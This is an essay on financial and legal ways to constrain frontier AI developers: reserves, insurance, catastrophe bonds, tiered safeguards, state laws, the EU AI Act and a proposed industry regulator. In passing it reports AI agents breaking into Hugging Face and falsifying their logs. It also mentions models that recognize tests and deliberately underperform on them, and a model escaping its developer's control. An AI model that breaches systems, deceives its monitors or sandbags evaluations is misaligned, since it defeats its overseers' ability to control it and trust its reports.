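Suppose Anthropic could cut a model's rate from 35 to 10 percent by delaying its release for a month of outside testing. The reserve would fall by $4.2 billion, saving about $420 million over a year. If the delay cost Anthropic a tenth of one month's revenue, it would lose about $565 million, so it would do better to release the model at once and set aside the larger reserve. But if the rates applied to a full year's revenue, the saving would be about $1.7 billion, and Anthropic would do better to wait.

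Both calculations assume that Anthropic has a better use for the money. It may not have one today, but it could soon, because about half of its spending commitments fall due by the end of 2030.

The categories also overlap. A model like Claude can pass outside tests and still reason in ways that nobody can fully verify, so it fits both of the lower rows. Anthropic would set aside from $0.85 billion to seven times as much, depending on which row a regulator chose. Developers would have a strong incentive to dispute that choice, as banks dispute risk weights.

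One reader objected that banks hold capital against financial losses, whereas the people most worried about AI fear extinction. The trader agreed that extinction matters more, but said money is probably the only means policymakers have to pressure companies. That seems too pessimistic, since a government can also order a company to stop.

### Insurance, proof of ability to pay and catastrophe bonds

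Compulsory liability insurance would give an outside company a financial stake in a model's safety. An insurer that expects to pay for a model's accidents has a reason to inspect the model, charge more to cover a dangerous one, or refuse to cover it. If the law forbids releasing an uninsured model, a refusal stops the release. The developer's investors cannot vote the insurer out, though the developer can look for a less careful one.

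The European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for high-risk AI in 2020, with liability of up to €2 million for deaths and injuries. The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of its 2022 draft directive on AI liability, and abandoned the draft in 2025. Legal scholar Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed a much stronger version. Developers would need insurance and would pay for certain kinds of harm even if they had been careful. Courts could also add punitive damages after a small accident that might have become a catastrophe.

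Insurers have been moving away from this kind of risk. In 2025, several large US insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. Specialist insurers cover AI, but typically for tens of millions of dollars at most. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Cover of $300 million would have paid a fifth of that settlement, and an attack on a power grid could cost far more.

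Lawmakers would therefore struggle to decide how much cover to require. If they required $10 billion and no insurer offered it, the rule would amount to a ban on new models that no one had decided to impose. If they required only what insurers already sell, the largest developers could buy it with a few hours' revenue.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents at the amount the industry can insure, but does not limit the damage an accident can cause. The cap is now about $16 billion. Japan did not cap liability, but it required only ¥120 billion of cover for a plant like Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down in 2011. By 2023 the Japanese government expected compensation alone to cost ¥9.2 trillion, about 77 times the required cover, and it had already taken control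 of the plant's operator.

An insurer's losses are also capped at the policy limit. If it covers $1 billion, it loses the same amount whether an accident causes $1 billion or $500 billion in damage. It will work hard to prevent common, moderate accidents, but it has no extra reason to prevent the worst ones. The punitive damages Weil proposes would partly correct this by making a small accident more expensive when it revealed a larger danger.

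AI developers could more easily copy the shared insurance pool used by US nuclear operators. Each operator buys its own insurance, but all of them must contribute to the pool after a large accident, so each has a financial reason to care whether the others are safe. A similar pool would give OpenAI a reason to worry about Anthropic's testing, which OpenAI understands better than most insurers do. Kierans and colleagues would also copy the rule that nuclear operators who fail to secure a plant can be liable for harm caused by outsiders. Without such a rule, a developer's insurer might owe nothing when criminals misuse a model.

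A looser rule would let a developer show that it could pay for an accident from its own assets. The oil company BP was self-insured when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people. Under political pressure, it suspended its dividend and put $20 billion into a compensation fund, and the disaster eventually cost it more than $65 billion. The people harmed were better off than if a small company had caused the spill, but BP's ability to pay did not prevent the spill. Anthropic, with almost $250 billion, could pass a demanding test of this kind without changing anything about its models.

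A catastrophe bond raises the money in advance. Investors might put $5 billion into a trust and receive interest plus a premium. If a defined disaster happened, the trust would pay the victims. Otherwise the investors would get their money back when the bond matured. Unlike shareholders, they would gain nothing from a developer's growth, so they would want it to be cautious. They would have no votes, but they could demand a higher premium on the next bond. If a worrying test result raised the premium from 4 to 10 percent, a $5 billion bond would cost the developer another $300 million a year, which is less than two days of revenue for Anthropic.

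The bond's terms must also define the disaster precisely. In 2017 the World Bank sold pandemic bonds that could pay out only if an outbreak had lasted at least twelve weeks and met several other conditions. The scheme paid about $196 million for COVID-19 in the spring of 2020, after the virus had spread around the world. An AI disaster would be even harder to define, because investigators might need months to prove that a particular model caused it. The bond's price would also not reflect the risk that AI kills everyone. thezvi observes that in that case Anthropic's shares and ordinary bonds would perform identically, and so would a catastrophe bond.

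### Mehta's automatic safeguards

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes placing tighter operating restrictions on risky models instead of requiring a larger financial reserve. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell and which few laws cover. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous findings to a government coordinator, and independent expert groups would respond with plans prepared in advance. Three measures would determine how tightly a developer must control each model.

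The first estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

compute at risk = C × A × R

C is the amount of computation used to train the model, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the industry's most autonomous system (for A) or most widely deployed system (for R).

Mehta's example is a hypothetical research agent that about 400 people use inside a company. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy is 0.70, and its reach is 0.15 because it can change code that outside products later depend on. Multiplying the three gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed little about the agent's tools, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. The coordinator uses these upper values, so a developer that discloses less faces tighter controls. Here the upper values give 6.4 × 10²⁵, which is above the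 threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier.

The next measure is cumulative red-team hours, the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour counts for more if the tester is independent of the company and has fuller access to the model.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
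| An outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

A model in the strictest tier needs 1,000 weighted hours, and the agent has far fewer. It also falls short on alignment robustness, a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. The agent scores 0.62 and needs 0.75. It reliably refuses harmful requests in simple tests but does worse on long tasks.

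Because of these results, the company must limit the agent's network access and stop it from changing code until an independent auditor has checked it. The company cannot give the agent more users or tools, and it must pass another independent evaluation before the coordinator reconsiders the agent's tier. All the thresholds are placeholders, and Mehta has not tested the system on a real model.

The buffers are one of six bank rules that Mehta adapts:

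| Bank rule | Version for AI developers |
|---|---|
| Capital against risk-weighted assets | More testing, audits and controls for riskier models |
| Surcharge for the most important banks | Stricter requirements for developers whose failure would affect the whole industry |
| Extra capital during a credit boom | Tighter controls when capabilities advance quickly across the industry |
| Public disclosure of risks | Public reports on computing power, safety tests and incidents |
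| "Living wills" for failing banks | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model |
| Technical experts at the regulator | Government staff who can check developers' claims |

The third adaptation is questionable. Regulators relax the credit-boom rule in a downturn so that banks can keep lending, but a dangerous model does not become safer when progress slows. Mehta defends relaxing the controls on political grounds, arguing that rules that visibly loosen in calmer periods may be more likely to survive changes of government.

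Mehta also lists seven ways the system could fail. Companies might capture the regulator, or game the measures. They might rush to pass a capability threshold before the rules tighten, or hide their progress. Heavy costs could protect large developers from smaller rivals, and strict rules could slow useful research or drive it underground. Some countries might not take part. The government might use the safety reports to spy on developers' capabilities or punish companies it dislikes. To limit this last danger, Mehta would restrict how officials use the data and make the system expire unless legislators renew it.

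Mehta wants to start with a voluntary pilot because the two US agencies that would run it have no power to demand incident reports. Until a law gives them that power, a developer could leave the pilot when the controls became expensive, so its limits would not be binding.

### What a payout limit for AI could look like

Of Mehta's six adaptations, the ban on giving a restricted model more users or tools is the closest to the bank payout limit, though none copies it. The ban acts directly on the danger, but it may cost investors very little if only the company's researchers use the model.

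An exact copy of the bank rule would take little from investors in an AI developer that plans to put its cash into growth and pays no dividend. A ban on share buybacks might also cost it little. Employees and founders would feel a ban on selling their own shares much more, and investors would feel a limit on new computing power. With invented numbers, a rule might look like this:

| Weighted testing hours, as a share of the requirement | Growth in computing power for training | Buybacks, and share sales by executives |
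|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | No limit | No limit |
| 75% to just under 100% | Up to 5% a quarter | None |
| Below 75% | None | None |

Mehta's research agent has 59 percent of its required hours, so its developer could not add computing power for training and the developer's executives could not sell shares. These limits could cost Anthropic far more than a reserve would. Its deal with SpaceXAI is due to cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, and a limit on growth could leave it paying for machines it was not allowed to train on. One idle month would cost as much as five years of lost return on a $5.9 billion reserve, though Anthropic could recover some of that cost by using the machines to serve customers.

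A limit on total computing power, like the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's total assets, would avoid disputes over risk weights. But the rule that triggers the limit would still depend on a measure of safety, and testing hours alone would be a poor measure because a developer could too easily increase them by paying for more testing.

The agent needs another 412 weighted hours of testing. An independent institute with full access could supply them in 412 hours of work, the outside contractor in about 841, and the company's own team in about 1,373. Ten people from the institute could finish in just over a week. The weights usefully encourage the company to give independent testers full access. But even at $500 an hour, the slowest option would cost less than $700,000, so a developer facing a $3.1 billion monthly bill would buy the hours immediately.

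The robustness score would be a better trigger, because the developer has to change how the model behaves to raise it. But if a score of 0.74 froze everyone's shares and 0.75 released them, the company's testers would be under enormous pressure not to report 0.74. An outside body would have to choose the questions and run the test.

### Whether anyone can measure the risk

Bank risk weights are crude, but a loan has a borrower who eventually repays or defaults, and an auditor can check a bank's total assets. Mehta concedes that AI capability has no comparable accounts to audit, and that no market continuously reprices a developer's risk. Anthropic now has traded shares and bonds, but their prices mostly reflect its business performance. Mehta also acknowledges a harsher criticism, that ratios and tiers could look rigorous and give false assurance, and replies that regulators should calibrate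 the measures in trials. This is a good reason to run a pilot, but not yet to let an untested score block billions of dollars of investment.

Mehta's formula for compute at risk also has a weakness that a trial might not reveal. Because it compares each model with the most autonomous one in the industry, a model's score can fall when a rival builds a more autonomous one. If a rival's system were twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the research agent's upper estimate would drop from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵. The agent would then leave the strictest tier without becoming any safer, unless the coordinator lowered the threshold.

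The formula also gives a very low score to a model that a developer has isolated from other systems, but OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated when they broke into Hugging Face. Mehta would set a minimum value for the reach of highly capable models, but with a minimum of 0.05, even a fully autonomous agent with the same training would score only 1.5 × 10²⁵, far below the strictest tier.

Developers would also try to choose favorable tests, as banks chose favorable risk models. The remedies regulators developed for banks could help. Mehta proposes that trained evaluators score autonomy and reach from standard tables, publish the result next to the developer's own figure, and let outside auditors investigate the difference. But banks' mistakes eventually showed up as bad loans, while a developer might use a misleading test for years before an accident exposed it.

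No reserve could cover the worst losses. This is partly true of banks too, which is why governments insure deposits and central banks lend in a crisis. But a central bank can create money to stop a bank run, and no comparable tool could recover a model that had escaped its developer's control. Reserves and insurance are therefore useful mainly for accidents that leave people alive to compensate, and preventing the rest requires safeguards that work before an accident happens.

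In both banking and AI, small companies complain that rules favor large ones. A reserve based on revenue can take a much larger share of a small company's cash. At the top rate, a start-up with $100 million in quarterly revenue and $60 million in cash would have to set aside $35 million, more than half of its cash, while Anthropic would set aside 2.4 percent. Bank regulators reduce this problem by requiring more capital from the largest banks, and Mehta would similarly put the strictest rules on the largest developers. That should protect most small companies, though not one that builds an exceptionally dangerous model.

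An AI model, unlike a bank loan, may behave differently when it is examined. Researchers have shown that some models can recognize a test and deliberately do badly on it, which could hide a dangerous capability. A model could also behave more safely during a robustness test than in ordinary use, in which case more hours of the same testing would make the developer look safer without revealing the problem. This is partly why Mehta gives extra weight to independent testers with full access, who can examine a model's internals as well as its answers. A regulator could also compare the test results with records of the model's behavior in ordinary use and count the worse of the two.

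## Limits set by law and enforced from outside

A developer cannot opt out of a law when the controls become expensive, as it could with Mehta's voluntary pilot. Its directors and shareholders cannot vote to waive the law, and its rivals have to obey it too. The European Union has used these advantages to give officials some power over dangerous models. California, New York and Illinois have used them much less, because their laws mainly require each company to follow a safety framework that it writes itself.

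### When a rule also covers rivals

Suppose two developers each have a model that needs three more months of testing. The table shows how much one developer earns, in billions of dollars, depending on what each does.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 10 | 5 |
| Developer releases early | 12 | 8 |

Releasing early pays more whatever the rival does, so both developers release early and earn $8 billion each. If both had waited, each would have earned $10 billion. A legal penalty of more than $3 billion for early release would make waiting the better choice for each developer, whatever the other did. If officials caught only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to exceed $6 billion.

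Investors in either company would earn more under such a law than without it. They would earn even more if officials exempted only their company, so they might support the law publicly while lobbying privately for an exemption.

The benefit depends on the law holding both companies to the same requirement. If one developer promises to pause when a model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the other promises to pause at 80, a law that enforces both promises lets only the second release a model that scores 70. The first developer's lawyers would probably advise raising the threshold or describing it more vaguely.

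### The three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, but it must then comply with them and must not mislead the public about whether it does.

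The law addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that, in a single incident, a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage, excluding falls in share prices.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Most incidents the law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face probably would not count as one of those. It might count under the category for a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. OpenAI's agents did falsify their logs, but the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could dispute that it did.

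New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators first passed a stronger version that, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), prohibited releases that pose a risk of critical harm. A developer could not have removed that prohibition by editing its own framework. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final text cut back developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry. The amended bill, published by the New York State Senate, omits the prohibition and closely follows California's law.

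New York adds a permanent office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can write rules to carry out the act and require developers to report more information. The act does not explicitly give the office power to set capability thresholds.

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Developers must register from January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not require them.

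The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of public documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

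These rules would stop an auditor from owning shares in Anthropic. However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the auditor may want to be hired again next year. The law requires the auditor to check whether the developer followed its framework, but not whether the framework was strict enough.

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for designating expert "independent verification organizations." Developers can choose whether to hire one, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The other law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. The laws could make it easier to find a competent auditor for the Illinois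 requirement, but they do not limit what a developer may release.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the limit | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | The developer | None in the law |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | The developer | Only for failing to register |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; registration starts in 2027, frameworks and audits in 2028 | The developer | Only for failing to register |
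| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted | Nobody; they concern auditors | None |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | The developer, but officials can overrule it | Yes |

New York and Illinois prohibit a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current registration filing. This requirement is not a safety license, because the filing contains contact details and ownership but no safety results. The penalty for a missing filing is $1,000 a day, which is about half a second of Anthropic's revenue.

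Only the state attorney general can sue a developer for breaking these laws, although the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California also lets certain employees sue over retaliation. Voters elect the attorney general in all three states, so investors cannot dismiss the attorney general, but they can donate to a rival candidate.

### Rewriting the framework

A developer can largely escape these laws by changing its framework before breaking it. All three require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Suppose that on March 1 a model crosses a threshold that requires a pause. The developer could raise the threshold on March 2, release the model on March 3 and publish the new framework at the end of the month. It would have to summarize its risk assessment at release, so a careful reader might notice the change sooner.

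The state could object if the justification was false or if the new framework no longer described any thresholds. But the developer can raise a threshold without anyone's approval. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause. The law could at most have required the company to publish and explain the change. A developer can also leave its strictest promises out of the document it writes for the state, as OpenAI reportedly did with its promise to stop at the Critical level.

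Legislators could close much of this gap by barring a company from using a weaker threshold until 90 days after publishing it. They could also ban changes to a threshold while a model exceeds it. The company could still correct a bad test, but not in time to release the model that had failed it.

### What European officials can do

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market, even if the developer is American. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

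The act does not set a capability threshold either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that helps developers show they comply with the act. Under the code, a developer decides in advance how much systemic risk it considers acceptable and may go ahead only if a model's risk stays within that level.

The Commission does not have to accept the developer's judgment, however. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the act, it can evaluate a model itself and tell the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. Rewriting a framework would not protect a developer from these demands, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses them.

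These powers are strongest once a model is on sale, which is too late to prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing.

### Why stopping a release matters more than a fine

Releasing a model on time instead of a quarter later could have brought Anthropic $5.4 billion in sales, or about $4.6 billion after the cost of serving customers. The table compares this gain with the largest penalties, including those in a federal proposal from June 2026. The proposal would have allowed fines of $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

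| Rule | Largest penalty | Share of the $4.6 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.02% |
| RAISE Act or SB 315, one repeat violation | $3 million | 0.07% |
| Federal draft, one violation lasting 90 days | $90 million | 2% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of yearly turnover | About $1.5 billion | 33% |

Even a $3 million fine equals about 23 minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The state laws do not specify how to count violations. If a court counted each day of a 90-day breach as a separate violation, total fines in New York or Illinois could reach $268 million, still less than 6 percent of the gain.

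The European figure is based on 2026 revenue of about $50 billion, which Anthropic would reach if its fourth-quarter revenue matched its third. But the act bases the fine on the previous financial year, which favors companies that grow quickly. Anthropic took in only $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and 3 percent of that is $75 million.

Even a small fine can deter a company, because directors who knowingly break the law breach their duty of loyalty, and customers may leave. But an order to stop selling a model takes away the gain from breaking the law. It also costs the company more as its business grows, even if legislators never raise the penalty.

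American officials have already stopped a release without a law written for the purpose. Thomas (2026) recounts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

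The Fable 5 episode shows that a government can act quickly against a valuable product. But it is a poor template for a safety limit, because developers did not know in advance what would trigger a ban or how to get one lifted. A well-connected company might negotiate better terms than a rival with a safer model.

A rule requiring government approval before a model's release would be more predictable. In May 2026, the Trump administration was considering such a rule for certain frontier models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of medicines. A model would stay off the market until officials approved it, so investors would gain nothing by persuading the company to ignore a bad result. The drawback is delay, since the FDA aims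 to finish a standard review of a new drug ten months after accepting the application, and a frontier model could be out of date by then.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress had not overridden the state laws by early December 2026, but the Trump administration had spent a year trying to weaken them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main steps. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws.

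The administration mainly objects to the kind of law that could bind a developer. Its March proposal to Congress would let states keep general laws on fraud and child protection, but states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development," according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

A lawsuit can weaken a state law even without a ruling. After Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's broad 2024 AI law, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a version based on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements.

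A federal law could also be stricter than the state laws it replaced. The June draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have required audits every six months, compared with once a year in Illinois. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and its own audit rules would have expired after that unless Congress renewed them.

The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that, at a panel in December, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticized the bill's three-year override of state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned that conflicting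 state rules are especially expensive for small businesses.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump can still veto a bill. Lau and colleagues also report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the authority to stop the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

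### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Unlike a single company's promise, it covers several rivals at once. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so any company can stop following it when a rival pulls ahead.

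Within a week, Trump put Jay Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force." Unless Congress gives the government more authority, it will have to rely on persuasion or on powers meant for other purposes, such as export controls.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei made the commitment in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. These evaluators could notice a dangerous result during training, months before the public would learn of it.

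But an evaluator with access still cannot stop a training run unless the company hands over that decision by contract or a law lets the evaluator report to an official who can order a halt. Under Illinois law, auditors will at least have a legal right to see what they need, whereas an embedded evaluator has access only as long as the company allows it.

### An industry regulator modeled on FINRA

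Thomas proposes to turn such voluntary arrangements into a body that developers would have to join. He bases it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under SEC supervision. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. Google published a similar plan in June 2026, and Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop another.

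In Thomas's version, every company with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. The company would have to pass the regulator's safety tests before releasing a model or using it, even internally. The regulator's staff would also examine how developers trained and monitored their models, and could order extra testing or stricter monitoring. A government supervisor could suspend a model or impose large fines. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

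The obvious danger is that the industry gains control of its own regulator, known as capture. Thomas would give independent governors two or three more seats on the board than industry governors, and let only the board remove its members. If the board wrote weak rules or none, the supervisor could write its own. A levy on computing power would pay for the staff, so the regulator would not depend directly on any one developer.

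These protections are sensible, but one of Thomas's rules would undermine them. A new independent governor would need majority support from the industry governors as well as the existing independent ones. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but the rule would let developers reject anyone they expected to be strict. The government supervisor could intervene, though Thomas acknowledges that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies and so control whichever agency acts as supervisor.

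Developers would also have a reason to support enforcement against their rivals, because each wants the others to bear the same costs. Thomas's proposed law would exempt safety coordination from antitrust rules, so competitors could agree on a delay with much less legal risk. He also proposes licensing the safety officers who approve evaluations. An officer who resigned rather than approve a dangerous model would then have a qualification that other developers recognized.

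Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Until then, Thomas suggests a voluntary version whose standards companies would have to follow to get federal contracts. That would put pressure on developers with large government customers but very little on others.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Any legal limit must also define who has to follow it, and a definition based on the computing power used in training can quickly become outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that lawmakers should regulate large developers as companies instead of regulating individual models. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Its training almost certainly used too little computing power to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

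Models like o1 also give better answers when they use more computing power to work on them, and a training threshold does not count that computing power. Regulators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing power used to generate artificial training data. Companies could exploit each of those decisions to stay below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using a company's total annual spending on AI research or computing power as the trigger instead. The rules could then cover everything the company does, including how it protects its research secrets and uses its models internally. This is close to how governments regulate banks and insurers, whose products change faster than the law.

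The existing state laws combine both approaches, but they define large developers by revenue, and only large developers face penalties for breaching a framework. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train an extremely capable model and face none of those penalties because it had not sold anything yet. A threshold based on spending would cover that start-up but would still miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model, so lawmakers may need a separate rule for models that fail specific safety tests.

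Officials also need a way to update the rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but only legislators can adopt them. Thomas would let the government supervisor change the membership threshold directly, because developers on the board would have an interest in choosing one that suited them.

### Moving abroad

Moving its headquarters abroad would do little to free a developer from state safety laws if it wanted to keep its American customers, though investors sometimes warn that strict rules will drive developers to other countries. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the California, New York and Illinois laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)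 calls the three laws a de facto national standard for the same reason.

The warning is more serious for models that a foreign company uses only internally or publishes for anyone to download. Thomas would prohibit American cloud companies from offering foreign models that had not passed the regulator's tests, and would keep a register of approved downloadable models. He accepts that a determined individual could still get an unapproved model. American developers would still have some reason to worry about foreign rivals, but they could no longer use competition with one another as an excuse.

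### Political spending by investors

Investors who cannot persuade a company to break a law can try to change the law, as banks did with their capital rules. In August 2025 a political group called Leading the Future announced more than $100 million in commitments to oppose strict AI regulation. Its early backers included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

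Money has also come from companies that want more regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Butler (2025) claims in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that AI companies put "hundreds of millions of dollars" into political committees in 2025, but gives no breakdown. He runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns against federal override of state laws.

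Technology companies have also lobbied Congress directly. Policy analysts at a May 2026 event described growing pressure from major firms for a federal standard that would replace state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). When Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he blamed such pressure for the lack of a federal law, complaining that many in Washington were "captive to special interests," the Springfield Business Journal reported.

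The industry's spending has not yet produced a federal law overriding state AI rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against an override in 2025, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 said that AI and data centers strongly influenced their vote. The industry had more success in New York, where it helped replace a ban on dangerous releases with a requirement that companies follow their own rules.

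Investors could afford to spend much more. One percent of Anthropic's first-day value is 175 times the $100 million that Leading the Future announced. Current state laws threaten them with fines of a few million dollars, but a law that could delay a major model by six months would give them a much stronger reason to pay for its repeal.
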